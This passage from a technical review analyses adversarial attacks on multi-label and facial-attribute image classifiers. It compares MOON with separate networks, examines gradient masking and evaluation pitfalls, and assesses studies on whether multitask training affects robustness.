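| Labels to reverse | Labels to keep | JMA | ML-CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 95% | about 90% |
| 10 | 10 | close to 90% | about 16 points lower |
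| 20 | 0 | 26% | 0% |

JMA was also about six times as fast in the test with five labels. In the last row, where all 20 labels had to change, ML-CW reversed fewer than 10% of the individual labels, but Song and colleagues reported about 95% on the same dataset. The two groups trained their own networks, and Tondi and colleagues started the search for λ at 0.01 and gave up on any image after an hour. ML-CW's settings may therefore account for part of JMA's lead.

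In an easier test, Tondi and colleagues chose target labels from combinations that occur in the training data, which meant reversing about two labels per image. JMA and ML-CW both succeeded on every image. LOTS, an attack closely related to FFA that pulls all the raw outputs towards fixed values, got 97.9% of individual labels right but all 20 right on only 66% of images. Independent errors would produce almost the same result, since 0.979²⁰ is about 65%. LOTS took its fixed values from the average outputs of up to 20 images with the target labels. Tondi and colleagues suspect that such averages can be implausible, because images with the same labels may look very different.

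None of these tests shows how much a keep set would increase the perturbation needed on MOON. Pascal VOC has 20 labels for separate objects, and a photograph contains one or two of them on average. CelebA's attributes all describe a single face, and some are closely linked. If the gradients of linked attributes are more closely aligned than those of Pascal VOC labels such as sofa and sheep, keeping one attribute while flipping the other will need a larger perturbation.

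### Attacks on the top few labels

Some systems report the k labels with the highest scores, where k is fixed. *TkML-AP* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) presents two attacks on these systems. The untargeted attack pushes every true label out of the top k. The targeted attack fills the top k with false labels that the attacker chooses. It does this by reducing the difference between the sum of the k highest scores and the sum of the chosen labels' scores. This difference is zero only when the chosen labels have the k highest scores.

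On Pascal VOC 2012, the untargeted attack succeeded on 99.6% of the images for k = 3. The targeted attack's success rate depended on the choice of labels. With the three highest-scoring false labels, it succeeded on 96.6% of the images, about the same as an adapted version of Rank I at 96.2%. With the ten lowest-scoring false labels, it succeeded on 57.0%, compared with 39.1% for Rank I.

These attacks change the ranking only as much as they need to. When Hu and colleagues computed the untargeted perturbation for the top three labels and then checked the top five, the success rate fell from 99.6% to 3.6%. Most of the true labels had moved down only a few places. An attacker who wants to hide an attribute from a program that uses all 40 scores would gain little from such an attack.

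Top-k attacks also don't hold any true labels in place, since they aim to remove them all. *GSBAK* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a later black-box attack, is still relevant to selective flips because it estimates gradients for several labels from the scores alone. It adds smooth random patterns to an image and records how much each pattern raises or lowers the probability of each target label. It then combines these measurements into a direction that raises the lowest of the target probabilities. Once the image crosses the decision boundary, the attack follows the boundary to find a smaller perturbation.

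One query returns the scores of all the labels, so an attacker could use the same queries to measure how each pattern affects the labels they want to keep, then try to solve the inequalities with estimated gradients. Errors in the estimates would matter more than in an ordinary attack, because the steps for two similar attributes nearly cancel and the small remainder has to be accurate. Reza and colleagues tested their attack on everyday objects and scenes and did not try to preserve true labels.

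### Choosing target sets that make sense together

Some attacks change linked labels together instead of trying to change one without the others. The attack in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* uses a knowledge graph of how labels relate to each other. It finds the smallest set of related labels that must also flip to keep the predictions consistent, and adds them to the attacker's target set. An iterative gradient attack then computes the perturbation. This is meant to evade a defender who uses the same graph to look for contradictions.

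On faces, changing linked labels together could also reduce the perturbation. For the clean-shaven man whose Goatee and No Beard gradients have a cosine of −0.8, suppose both gradients have length 1 and the scores are −1.0 for Goatee and 0.5 for No Beard. The smallest perturbation that flips Goatee has length 1.00 and also flips No Beard. Keeping No Beard unchanged raises the length to 1.12 and makes the classifier report both a goatee and no beard, a contradiction that is easier to catch.

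Tests that require an exact set of labels can penalise attacks that change extra labels for consistency. Tondi and colleagues also ran SemA-ML, a newer attack that searches a knowledge graph to keep all the predicted labels consistent. It failed on every image when it had to reverse five random labels and keep the other 15. Random changes often produce nonsensical combinations, and any extra change the attack makes for consistency counts as a failure.

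## When a failed flip is evidence of robustness

On the separate networks, FGS and FFA produced adversarial images from most faces for Big Nose and Young, but from none for Wavy Hair and Wearing Necklace. In 2016, Rozsa and colleagues concluded that the networks for some attributes are "generally robust to adversarial inputs". They found this surprising because no earlier network had shown such robustness without special training. In 2018, they wrote only that some attributes "cannot be flipped" on these networks.

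Even the later wording is too strong. A successful flip proves that a small adversarial perturbation exists, but one may also exist when the attack fails to find it. Showing that the Wavy Hair network is robust would require ruling out every imperceptible perturbation, including those that FGS and FFA don't test.

### Attacks with no limit on distortion

An attacker who may change the image as much as they like should always be able to flip the answer, because they could replace the photograph with one that gets the opposite answer. Such a photograph almost certainly exists for all 40 separate networks, because each was more accurate than it would have been if it had given every face the more common answer.

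Yet iterative FFA flipped only 65.7% of the correct decisions when Rozsa and colleagues applied no PASS cut-off. The search failed on the other 34.3%, or about 12,400 decisions. At a cut-off of 0.95, 40.3% of the attempts failed. In about 85% of these failures, the search never crossed the decision boundary. In the other 15%, it crossed the boundary but changed the image too much to meet the cut-off, as one would expect if the boundary were far away.

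When the search fails, an imperceptible flip may or may not exist for that face. Rozsa and colleagues report the unlimited results only as a total over all attributes, so we don't know how many of the failures were for Wavy Hair or Wearing Necklace.

The same check is less informative for line search, which flipped 47.2% without a cut-off. Line search follows one straight line, and far along it many colour values reach 0 or 255 and the face turns into noise. A network for a rare attribute may well classify noise as "absent" too. Iterative FFA can change direction along the way, so its failures are stronger evidence of robustness.

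### Vanishing gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial images, even though such images may exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

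"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three causes of misleading gradients. Some defences include operations that have no usable derivative, and some add randomness, so the gradient varies from one run to the next. In very deep or repeated computations, the gradient can also vanish or explode. The separate networks contain no defence and, once trained, no randomness, so a vanishing gradient is the most plausible of the three.

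If each of 16 layers halved the signal during backpropagation, the gradient at the pixels would be 65,536 times smaller than the signal at the output. That would not stop iterative FFA, which scales up even a tiny gradient, but a gradient of exactly 0 has no direction to follow. The gradient can be 0 in a VGG network because its units output 0 for any negative input, and their derivative is then also 0. If every unit in one layer is inactive for a face, no signal reaches the pixels.

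The search can also get stuck when the gradient isn't zero. It might lower a score from 0.8 to 0.3 and reach a point where every small change raises it again, although a larger change in another direction would cross the threshold.

Even a zero gradient on a face would not show whether the network is fragile there. The score might stay constant under every imperceptible change, which would make the network robust on that face, or it might drop sharply after a short distance. Rozsa and colleagues don't report the sizes of their gradients, so vanishing gradients remain a hypothesis.

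### Standard checks for misleading robustness

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that an attack has failed because of poor gradients. The separate networks with Euclidean loss clearly show one of them, and two remain unchecked:

| Warning sign | Result on the separate networks |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | No: 36.6% for line-search FFA, 59.7% for iterative FFA |
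| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | No test |
| Unlimited attacks fall short of 100% | Yes: 65.7% for iterative FFA |
| Random sampling finds flips that gradients miss | No test |
| A looser limit does not raise success | No: 47.0% at a PASS of 0.99, 65.7% without a cut-off |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Rozsa and colleagues ran each attack once and then counted the results at different cut-offs. Every flip that passes a strict cut-off also passes a looser one, so loosening the cut-off could not have lowered the count.

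A network can also show none of the five signs and still be fragile. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside the network. It passes all five checks, but an attack that averages the gradient over many random draws defeats it. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four more defences that pass the checks even though standard attacks overestimate their robustness.

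Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, also recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether more attacks succeed, starting the search from random points near the image, and trying attacks that need no gradients. Another test they recommend is whether perturbations computed on a similar network transfer. They warn against relying on FGS alone, because its inventors designed it to demonstrate a property of neural networks, not as a strong attack.

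They also advise against counting nearly identical attacks as independent evidence. This applies to FGS and FFA on a separate network, where both start from the gradient of the same score. The failure of both on Wavy Hair is therefore only slightly stronger evidence of robustness than the failure of FFA alone.

Current evaluations often use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes three of them as following gradients in different ways and the fourth, Square Attack, as using none. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that when AutoAttack's creators tested it on more than 50 defended networks, measured robustness fell in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. The review also cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established method for training robust networks,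 can mask gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates, so ordinary training settings can cause masking unintentionally.

The attack software can also be at fault. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue that many robustness claims rest on unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets, and they present a benchmark that ranks implementations of the same attacks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that several popular programs return the last image of a search even if an earlier one fooled the network. Iterative FFA avoids this error by stopping at the first flip, but line search can step over an early flip.

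### Stronger attacks on the resistant networks

AutoAttack would need some changes for the separate networks, because one of its losses compares the scores of several classes and each of these networks has only one score. A new loss would not help much either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which designs an attack for each of thirteen published defences, usually begins by improving the loss. But if the loss L depends only on a single score f(x), its gradient is

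∇ₓL = L′(f(x)) · ∇ₓf(x)

A different loss can only rescale or reverse this gradient, so a stronger attack on the Wavy Hair network has to change something else, such as the starting point. It could also push the network's internal features towards those of a wavy-haired face, as LOTS does. This could still work if the gradient vanishes only in the last few layers.

The easiest test would be to try the perturbations generated on MOON against the separate networks. FFA flipped almost every attribute on MOON, so Rozsa and colleagues already had perturbations for most of the attributes it failed to flip on the separate networks. If even one imperceptible perturbation for Wavy Hair also flipped that attribute on the separate network, the claim that no such perturbation exists would be false. They tested transfer between separate networks but do not report transfer from MOON.

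No later study appears to have attacked these resistant networks with stronger methods. Stronger attacks on other attribute classifiers have usually succeeded, as in experiments by Chhabra et al. and Joshi et al., but neither group attacked Wavy Hair or Wearing Necklace.

### Label imbalance

A network trained mostly on faces without necklaces may give nearly every face a score far below the threshold, making "absent" hard to reverse. Zheng and colleagues note in their survey that such imbalance biases attribute classifiers towards the more common answer. The table compares the attributes that Rozsa and colleagues name, using label ratios from *Class Rectification Hard Mining for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2017) and the disagreements that Wu and colleagues found between two annotators. The results for Wearing Earrings and Wearing Hat are for line-search FFA only.

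| Attribute | Faces flipped | Rarer to commoner label | Disagreements in 1,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Nose | most | 1:3 | 286 |
| Young | most | 1:4 | 169 |
| Wavy Hair | none | 1:2 | 299 |
| Wearing Earrings | none | 1:4 | 50 |
| Wearing Necklace | none | 1:7 | 49 |
| Wearing Hat | none | 1:19 | 14 |

Imbalance can't explain the whole pattern. Wavy Hair has the most balanced labels in the table and still resisted the attack, while Young and Wearing Earrings are equally unbalanced and had opposite results. Imbalance should also make the rarer answer easier to reverse. About 120 of every 1,000 faces are labeled Wearing Necklace, so FFA should have easily turned at least some of the correct "present" answers into "absent".

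The disagreements make it even harder to attribute the Wavy Hair result to robustness. Two people gave different answers on 299 of 1,000 faces, so a network that reflected this uncertainty would score many faces close to 0, and a small perturbation should flip those. Big Nose is about as ambiguous to people, and its network flipped easily. A failed search explains this contrast better than a distant boundary does, though Rozsa and colleagues report no scores that would confirm it. They also don't report training a second network for the same attribute from different starting weights, which would show whether the resistance comes from the attribute or from one training run.

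Another problem with Wearing Necklace is that 55.8% of the "present" labels were wrong in the cropped faces that Wu and colleagues checked, possibly because the original annotators saw whole photographs in which the necklace was visible. If the necklace is rarely visible in the crops, a network has little basis for answering "present". A program that always answers "absent" would resist every attack and be useless, so a low flip rate is weak evidence of robustness unless the network can also detect the attribute.

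### Training loss and training time

The loss used to train the networks had a large effect on the attacks. With line search and a PASS of at least 0.95, FFA flipped 13,268 correct decisions on networks trained with the Euclidean loss and 21,218 on networks trained with softmax. The softmax networks started with slightly more correct decisions, but the attack's success rate was also higher on them, at 57.2% compared with 36.6%.

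Rozsa and colleagues conclude that softmax networks are more vulnerable than Euclidean ones, in line with other research. However, the gap is almost the same without a PASS cut-off to limit distortion, at 47.2% and 67.0%. A flip exists for nearly every face if distortion is unlimited, so a gap at that setting reflects how well the search works on each kind of network. Most of the apparent robustness of the Euclidean networks could therefore be due to the search working less well on them.

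One possible reason is that the Euclidean loss is lowest when a network outputs exactly +1 for every face with the attribute and exactly −1 for every face without it. A network that comes close to this has a nearly constant score around most faces, so the attack has little gradient to follow. The softmax loss keeps falling as the two scores move apart, so it doesn't push the network toward a constant score in the same way. Measuring the gradients of both kinds of network would test this conjecture.

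Longer training did not make the networks harder to attack. The table gives the number of correct decisions that line search flipped after two passes through the data and after full training. The last column gives the number of cases that appear in both.

| Loss and attack | Two passes | Fully trained | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, FGS | 6,393 | 8,345 | 4,616 |
| Euclidean, FFA | 13,621 | 13,268 | 9,881 |
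| Softmax, FGS | 6,833 | 12,047 | 5,896 |
| Softmax, FFA | 16,371 | 21,218 | 15,259 |

FFA flipped about the same number of decisions on the Euclidean networks before and after full training. About 27% of the cases from the early networks dropped out, but nearly as many new ones replaced them. On the softmax networks, FFA flipped 30% more decisions after full training. On average, more than 30% of the perturbed images from the early Euclidean networks still fooled the fully trained network for the same attribute.

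### Natural adversarial samples

Rozsa and colleagues also used the attacks to look for natural adversarial samples, which are misclassified images that an imperceptible perturbation would correct. With a PASS of at least 0.95, line-search FFA corrected about 73% of the separate networks' wrong decisions on training images (2,753 of 3,790). It flipped only 36.6% of the correct decisions.

Many of these errors remained after further training. After two passes through the data, 2,918 wrong decisions were natural adversarial samples. Full training corrected 1,048 of them. A small perturbation could still correct 1,639 of the remaining errors, but not the other 231.

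Rozsa and colleagues had expected training to fix such errors easily, since a small change to the image was enough to correct them. They suggest that a convolutional network can't make such a local correction because it applies the same weights across the whole image, so changing the weights to fix one spot also alters the response everywhere else. It may also worsen the results for other faces, and training minimises the average loss over more than 160,000 of them.

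Errors may be easier to flip because they tend to lie near the threshold. Take 100 faces that each have a 95% chance of having an attribute, judging by their looks, and 100 that have a 60% chance. An ideal network trained with the Euclidean loss gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.2, so it classifies all 200 as having the attribute. It is wrong on 5 of the clear faces and 40 of the doubtful ones. About 89% of its errors have a score of 0.2, compared with 39% of its correct answers. If the gradients are equally long, most errors need a much smaller perturbation than most correct answers.

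But an error can be easy to correct even when the network has learned nothing about the right answer. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) studied such corrections on classifiers of small everyday images, changing each colour value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. A 16-layer VGG network trained on random labels had an accuracy of 9.94%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Helpful perturbations raised this to 99.86%. For the same kind of network trained on good labels, helpful perturbations raised accuracy from 92.90% to 100%, and harmful ones reduced it to 0%.

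These classifiers' answers were easy to flip, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. A yes-or-no attribute has only one other answer, so correcting an error takes the same kind of flip as causing one. Natural adversarial samples are therefore not evidence that a network had almost learned the right answer. Tao and colleagues point out that someone who supplies the test images could perturb them to hide a bad classifier's mistakes.

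The separate networks partly fit this picture. Iterative FFA corrected 75.3% of their errors with a PASS of at least 0.95 and 75.4% with no cut-off, so when the search could correct an error, it almost always did so imperceptibly. The remaining quarter are more failures of the search.

Wrong labels explain why so many errors survived training. Wu and colleagues judged 43.4% of CelebA's "present" labels for Bald to be wrong, and 30% of those for Wearing Necktie. *MAAD-Face* (2020) puts the accuracy of CelebA's labels at 85%, whereas the separate networks' answers matched the labels in 90.5% of the decisions in the attack experiment. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two samples may contain different mixes of labels, but some of the 3,790 "errors" are probably correct answers for mislabelled faces. In those cases, the perturbation changes a correct answer to a wrong one, and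 if further training leaves the answer unchanged, the network has not learned the wrong label.

Of the 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA, 441 have contradictory labels for Wavy Hair. If a network gives both pictures in such a pair the same answer, its prediction will contradict one of the labels, however long it trains.

Bad labels, closeness to the threshold and fragile boundaries may all help explain why errors seemed easier to flip. Relabelling the 3,790 decisions by hand would show how many are real errors. One could then compare the real errors with correct decisions that have equally strong scores. If both flip equally often, closeness to the threshold would be a sufficient explanation.

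## Whether multi-label networks are easier to attack

Rozsa and colleagues flipped more decisions on MOON than on the separate networks. Concluding from this that multi-label networks are easier to attack takes four premises:

- The experiment counted the kind of flip that the attacker wants.
- More flips on MOON mean that smaller perturbations are enough there, and not only that the search fails less often.
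- The difference comes from sharing a network and not from something else in the training.
- Other multi-label networks behave like MOON.

### Four goals for an attacker

An attacker may want to make any one answer wrong, one chosen answer wrong, one chosen answer wrong while leaving the rest unchanged, or all the answers wrong. Extra labels affect the difficulty of each goal differently.

If the attacker needs only one wrong answer, on any attribute, they can pick the attribute with the closest decision boundary, so an extra attribute can only make the attack easier. For example, if an imperceptible perturbation can flip each of 40 independent attributes on 5% of faces, at least one can be flipped on 87% of faces. If the attacker has to make every answer wrong, or change some and keep the rest unchanged, each extra attribute adds a condition and can only make the attack harder. If only one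 chosen attribute has to change and the others may change too, extra attributes matter only if training on them moves the chosen attribute's boundary.

An attacker who may flip any of 40 attributes has 40 decision boundaries to choose from, whether one network predicts all the attributes or 40 separate networks predict one each. The number of labels therefore can't make the shared network easier to attack than the separate ones. Sharing a network affects vulnerability only if it changes the distances to the boundaries or the alignment of the gradients.

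The table shows the effect of alignment in a linear example. All 40 attributes are at a distance of 1 from their boundaries, and the cosine between any two of the directions towards those boundaries is the same.

| Goal | Shortest perturbation, cosine 0 | Shortest perturbation, cosine 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One chosen answer wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One chosen answer wrong, the other 39 scores frozen | 1.00 | 1.18 |
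| All 40 answers wrong | 6.32 | 1.77 |

If sharing a network aligned the gradients like this, it would make flipping only the chosen attributes slightly harder and flipping every attribute much easier. Among real attributes, some pairs of gradients align and others point in opposing directions.

### MOON and the separate networks

With a PASS of at least 0.95, iterative FFA flipped 73.8% of the correct decisions on MOON and 59.7% on the separate networks trained with the same Euclidean loss. With line search, the figures were 44.0% and 36.6%. MOON made slightly more correct decisions before the attack, but this doesn't explain the gap, because when all 40,000 decisions are counted, right or wrong, iterative FFA still flipped about 75% on MOON and 61% on the separate networks.

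The gap depends heavily on the PASS cut-off:

| PASS cut-off | MOON | Separate, Euclidean | Separate, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.7% | 80.5% |
| 0.90 | 81.9% | 63.6% | 80.4% |
| 0.95 | 73.8% | 59.7% | 78.4% |
| 0.99 | 49.9% | 47.0% | 64.8% |

The attack flips more of MOON's correct decisions than those of the Euclidean separate networks, by 18.6 percentage points without a cut-off but only 2.9 points with a cut-off of 0.99. On both designs, nearly half of the correct decisions flip with a perturbation that is extremely hard to see. Almost all of the difference comes from the other half, where the search on the separate networks often found no perturbation that flipped the decision.

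This lead is hard to interpret because a failed search is weak evidence of robustness. Without a cut-off, iterative FFA failed to flip 34.3% of the separate networks' correct decisions and 15.7% of MOON's. If a better attack found imperceptible flips for half of the failures on each design, the rate at 0.95 would rise to 76.9% on the separate networks and 81.7% on MOON, narrowing the gap from 14.1 points to 4.8.

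The failures are also concentrated in certain attributes. FFA could not flip Wavy Hair or Wearing Necklace on the separate networks, whereas it flipped almost every attribute on MOON. If FFA had failed completely on ten of the 40 separate networks, its success rate on the other thirty would have averaged about 80%, higher than its average on MOON. The average over all attributes could be the same if every separate network were somewhat harder to attack than MOON.

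#### Correcting errors

Iterative FFA corrected 94.6% of MOON's errors, which are its natural adversarial samples, and 75.3% of the separate networks' errors. The gap is about 19 points at every cut-off. Nearly all the corrections found were imperceptible on both designs, so the gap again reflects how often the search found a correction.

The two sets of errors also differ. On these images, FFA corrected about 2,570 of MOON's 2,712 errors and about 2,850 of the separate networks' 3,790. If joint training had fixed mainly the errors far from the threshold, the remaining errors would be easier to correct even if MOON's boundaries were no more fragile. Comparing only the decisions that both designs got wrong would test this, but Rozsa and colleagues don't report that comparison.

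#### The training loss

Separate networks trained with softmax were easier to attack than MOON. Their flip rate was 78.4% at a cut-off of 0.95, compared with 73.8% for MOON, and the gap widened to 15 points at 0.99. Using separate networks therefore does not by itself make a classifier robust. Switching the separate networks' loss from Euclidean to softmax raised their flip rate by 18.7 points, more than the 14.1-point gap between the Euclidean networks and MOON.

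This doesn't refute the claim either, because the comparison changes both the loss and the design. With the loss held fixed, MOON was easier to attack. The untested combination is a multi-label network trained with a probability loss, which is also the one of most practical interest because most current attribute classifiers are of that kind.

#### Flips that leave the rest intact

The 73.8% includes every perturbation that flips the chosen attribute, even if it also changes some of the other 39. Many of MOON's flips also changed related attributes, so they would fail a test that required the others to stay the same. With separate networks, flipping one attribute changed related ones less often.

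If flips on the separate networks never had side effects, at least 81% of MOON's flips would have to be free of them for MOON to keep its lead. Rozsa and colleagues don't report that share, and they measured side effects between separate networks only for line search. Their results therefore support the claim when only the chosen attribute matters, but the order could reverse when the other attributes must stay the same. An attack designed to preserve the other attributes might also do better than FFA on both designs.

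### The theorem of Mao and colleagues

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, reached the opposite conclusion, that networks trained on more tasks are harder to attack. They define vulnerability as the largest change in the loss that a perturbation of limited size can cause, averaged over the images. For a network with M tasks, the loss is the mean of the M individual losses. If the perturbation is small, its largest effect is proportional to the length of the gradient of this mean loss:

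R = (1/M) · Σᵢ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of task i's loss with respect to the pixels. Suppose that every gradient has the same expected squared length σ² and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. Expanding the square gives M terms of σ² and M(M − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by M²:

E‖R‖² = σ² · (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M

Relative to a single task, the vulnerability is therefore

√((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

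The theorem itself allows a different covariance for each pair of gradients. For 40 tasks, the formula gives 0.16 if the gradients are uncorrelated and 0.56 if every pair correlates at 0.3. Correlation also limits how far adding tasks can lower this value, which never falls below 0.55 when the correlation is 0.3.

The numbers 0.16 and 0.56 are the reciprocals of 6.32 and 1.77, the lengths needed to make all 40 answers wrong in the linear example. In both cases, attacking all the tasks at once is hard because the gradients partly cancel.

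#### Assumptions

The theorem assumes that all tasks have equal weights, that their gradients have the same typical size and average to zero, and that perturbations are limited in L2 norm and small enough for a linear approximation. Mao and colleagues justify the zero average by saying that training has converged. But convergence brings the average gradient with respect to the weights close to zero, which does not directly constrain the gradient with respect to the pixels. The assumption of equal size failed in one of their experiments, where adding depth estimation made the joint gradient larger. They attribute this to the large range of depth values.

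The choice of norm can also remove the benefit. Suppose that each of the 40 tasks depends on its own patch of the image. The gradients are then perpendicular, and the L2 length of their mean is 0.16 of the length for a single task. Under an L-infinity limit, however, the relevant length is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is as large for the mean as for a single task because no entries cancel. The attacker can change every patch by the full amount at once. Attributes such as Bald and Goatee, which depend on different parts of the face, come close to this case.

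#### What the theorem implies for faces

An attack on one attribute can succeed while barely changing the mean loss. If a perturbation raises the loss for Eyeglasses by 1 and leaves the other 39 losses unchanged, the mean rises by only 0.025. The small change in the mean doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants to hide a pair of glasses.

The derivation also applies to 40 separate networks attacked jointly, whose gradients are probably less correlated than MOON's. If the correlation were 0.3 in the shared network and 0 between the separate ones, with gradients of equal length, the vulnerability would be 0.56 for the shared network and 0.16 for the separate ones. According to the theorem, separate networks are therefore less vulnerable to an attack on all the attributes at once, unless sharing also shortens the gradients.

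### Experiments on attacks against a single task

To test whether sharing shortens a task's gradient, Mao and colleagues trained each network on a main task with one or more auxiliary tasks, attacked only the main task, and compared the results with those for a network trained on that task alone.

On Cityscapes, a dataset of driving scenes, one main task was semantic segmentation, which assigns a category such as "road" to every pixel. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 100. The single-task network scored 48.58 on clean images and 5.04 under the strongest attack, while the best network with an added task scored 6.24 under that attack. For depth estimation, a 100-step attack raised the single-task network's error from 1.8 to 10.8. With an added task, the error under attack was 9.69. The extra tasks helped in both cases, but most of the loss in accuracy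 remained.

In a larger experiment, Mao and colleagues used 11 tasks from Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes, and trained a network for each of the 110 pairings of a main task with an auxiliary task. The attack had 50 steps and could change each colour value by at most 4. Under this attack, performance on the main task was better than the single-task baseline in 90 of the 110 cases, with an average relative improvement of 10.23%. Adding segmentation improved one kind of depth estimation by 59%, but adding shading prediction made another kind 17% worse.

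The count of 90 needs a correction for how they chose the networks. For each pair of tasks, they tried two weights for the auxiliary loss, 0.1 and 0.01, and kept the one that gave higher accuracy under attack, but they compared it with a single baseline run. If the auxiliary tasks had no effect and training runs differed only by luck, the better of two runs would beat a single baseline run two-thirds of the time, or in about 73 of 110 cases. The count of 90 is still above 73, but by much less than it is above 55, the number expected by chance without this selection.

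These networks also differ from MOON, which gives all 40 attributes the same weight. They give the main task a weight of 1 and the auxiliary task a low weight, so the auxiliary task contributes little to training.

### The reply by Ghamizi and colleagues

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2021), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues repeated the work on Taskonomy with 935 combinations of tasks. Their standard attack could change each colour value by up to 8, twice the earlier limit. They confirmed that extra tasks helped when the attack had an L2 limit. Under an L-infinity limit, extra tasks did not reliably help, whether the attack targeted one task or all of them. With two larger network designs, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than their single-task counterparts were.

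Ghamizi and colleagues give detailed results for five tasks, each trained alone and with each of the other four. They measure vulnerability as the increase in error under attack relative to the error on clean images. Adding a second task lowered vulnerability in 11 of the 20 pairs and raised it in 9. Segmentation was always more vulnerable with a second task, while surface normals, which describe the direction each surface faces, were always less vulnerable. They claim that no single-task network was more vulnerable than the multi-task ones, but their results for surface normals and edges contradict this. The results support the weaker conclusion that adding a task may increase or reduce vulnerability.

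A stronger attack changed the picture again. Auto-PGD is a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that adjusts its own step size. The table shows the relative increase in error for edge prediction under both attacks, where a higher number means a more vulnerable network:

| Task added to edge prediction | Standard PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 81.8 |
| Segmentation | 12.9 | 135.4 |
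| Depth, measured along the camera's axis | 19.3 | 171.8 |
| Depth, measured as straight-line distance | 18.4 | 159.7 |
| Surface normals | 15.2 | 138.8 |

Every added task seemed to protect edge prediction under standard PGD but made it more vulnerable under Auto-PGD. The comparison of MOON with separate networks also depends on the attack used, FFA, and a stronger attack could change that ranking.

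To explain why some tasks help and others hurt, Ghamizi and colleagues derive a limit on how much one more task can increase the vulnerability to a joint attack. With equal weights, the increase is at most

ε · (E‖g_new‖ + maxᵢ E‖gᵢ‖)

where ε is the size of the perturbation, g_new is the gradient of the added task and the maximum runs over the tasks already under attack. They conclude that the vulnerability of the individual tasks matters more than their number. The formula alone can't establish this, because it is an upper limit and always positive, even for a task that makes the network more robust. The better evidence is experimental. In the four combinations they plot, vulnerability rose mainly when they added segmentation.

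On this view, the effect of adding a 41st attribute to MOON would depend on the attribute. Some defences use the same idea and choose auxiliary tasks for their effect on robustness. *GAT* (2023) combines this with training on adversarial images.

### Varying how much of the network is shared

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, came closer to a matched comparison of shared and separate networks. They used the same basic design throughout and varied how many of its five blocks of layers the tasks shared, from none to all. One set of networks performed segmentation, depth estimation and surface-normal prediction on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes. They attacked one task at a time and divided the average damage to the other two by the damage to the target:

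| Task under attack | No sharing | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Depth | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Surface normals | 0.17 | 0.53 |

Damage to the other tasks rose with sharing in all three cases, like the collateral flips on MOON. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sharing makes a network less robust. That is true if the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, but an attacker who must leave the other tasks intact would find the shared network harder to attack.

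Sharing seems to make the attacked task itself more fragile for surface normals and depth, but not for segmentation. Zhang and colleagues report the damage averaged over all three tasks, from which we can calculate the damage to the target. The average equals the target's damage multiplied by (1 + 2t)/3, where t is the ratio in the table. If both sets of figures describe the same networks, an attack on segmentation reduces segmentation performance by about 89% without sharing and 88% with full sharing, so all of the extra damage is to the other tasks. The damage to the target rises from about 53% to 101% for surface normals and from about 196% to 308% for depth. These figures can exceed 100% because an error can more than double.

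With five tasks on Taskonomy, full sharing reduced the average damage from attacks on segmentation (from 248% to 231%) and depth (from 117% to 104%) but raised it for attacks on surface normals, keypoints and edges. Sharing had no consistent effect on vulnerability to an attack designed to harm all the tasks at once. That attack did more damage to the fully shared network on NYUv2 (89% compared with 73%) but less on Taskonomy (196% compared with 274%).

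None of these experiments used facial attributes. Most of the tasks involve predicting a value for every pixel, whereas MOON predicts 40 binary attributes for the whole face, so the results may not apply to facial attribute classifiers.

### How many labels one perturbation can flip

*Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2020) defines a classifier's attackability on an image as the largest number of labels that a perturbation of limited size can make wrong. A value of at least 1 means that the attacker can make some label wrong, and a value of 40 on MOON would mean that the attacker can make every label wrong at once.

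Attackability depends on both distance and alignment. In the earlier example, the two attributes are at distances of 1.0 and 0.5 with a cosine of 0.8, and flipping the first also flips the second. If the perturbation is limited to a length of 1.05, the attackability is 2. If the directions were perpendicular, flipping both would take a length of 1.12, so the attackability would be only 1. Sharing a network could therefore raise attackability even without changing any individual distance.

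Finding the exact value is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Yang and colleagues instead build up a set of labels one at a time:

1. For each remaining label, estimate the distance to the boundary from the score and gradient at the current perturbed image.
2. Choose a label with one of the smallest distances and add it to the target set.
3. Compute a new perturbation that flips the whole target set and holds the other labels.
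4. Repeat until the perturbation exceeds the size limit or no labels remain.

A more thorough search would run a full attack for every candidate label before choosing one. By their formulas, reaching ten labels out of 40 would take 364 attacks with the thorough search and nine with the shortcut. In tests on stalking apps, proteins, everyday photographs and satellite images, the shortcut flipped about as many labels as the thorough search, and clearly more than choosing labels at random or following the total loss. Either search gives only a lower limit on attackability, because it may miss a larger set of labels that can be flipped together.

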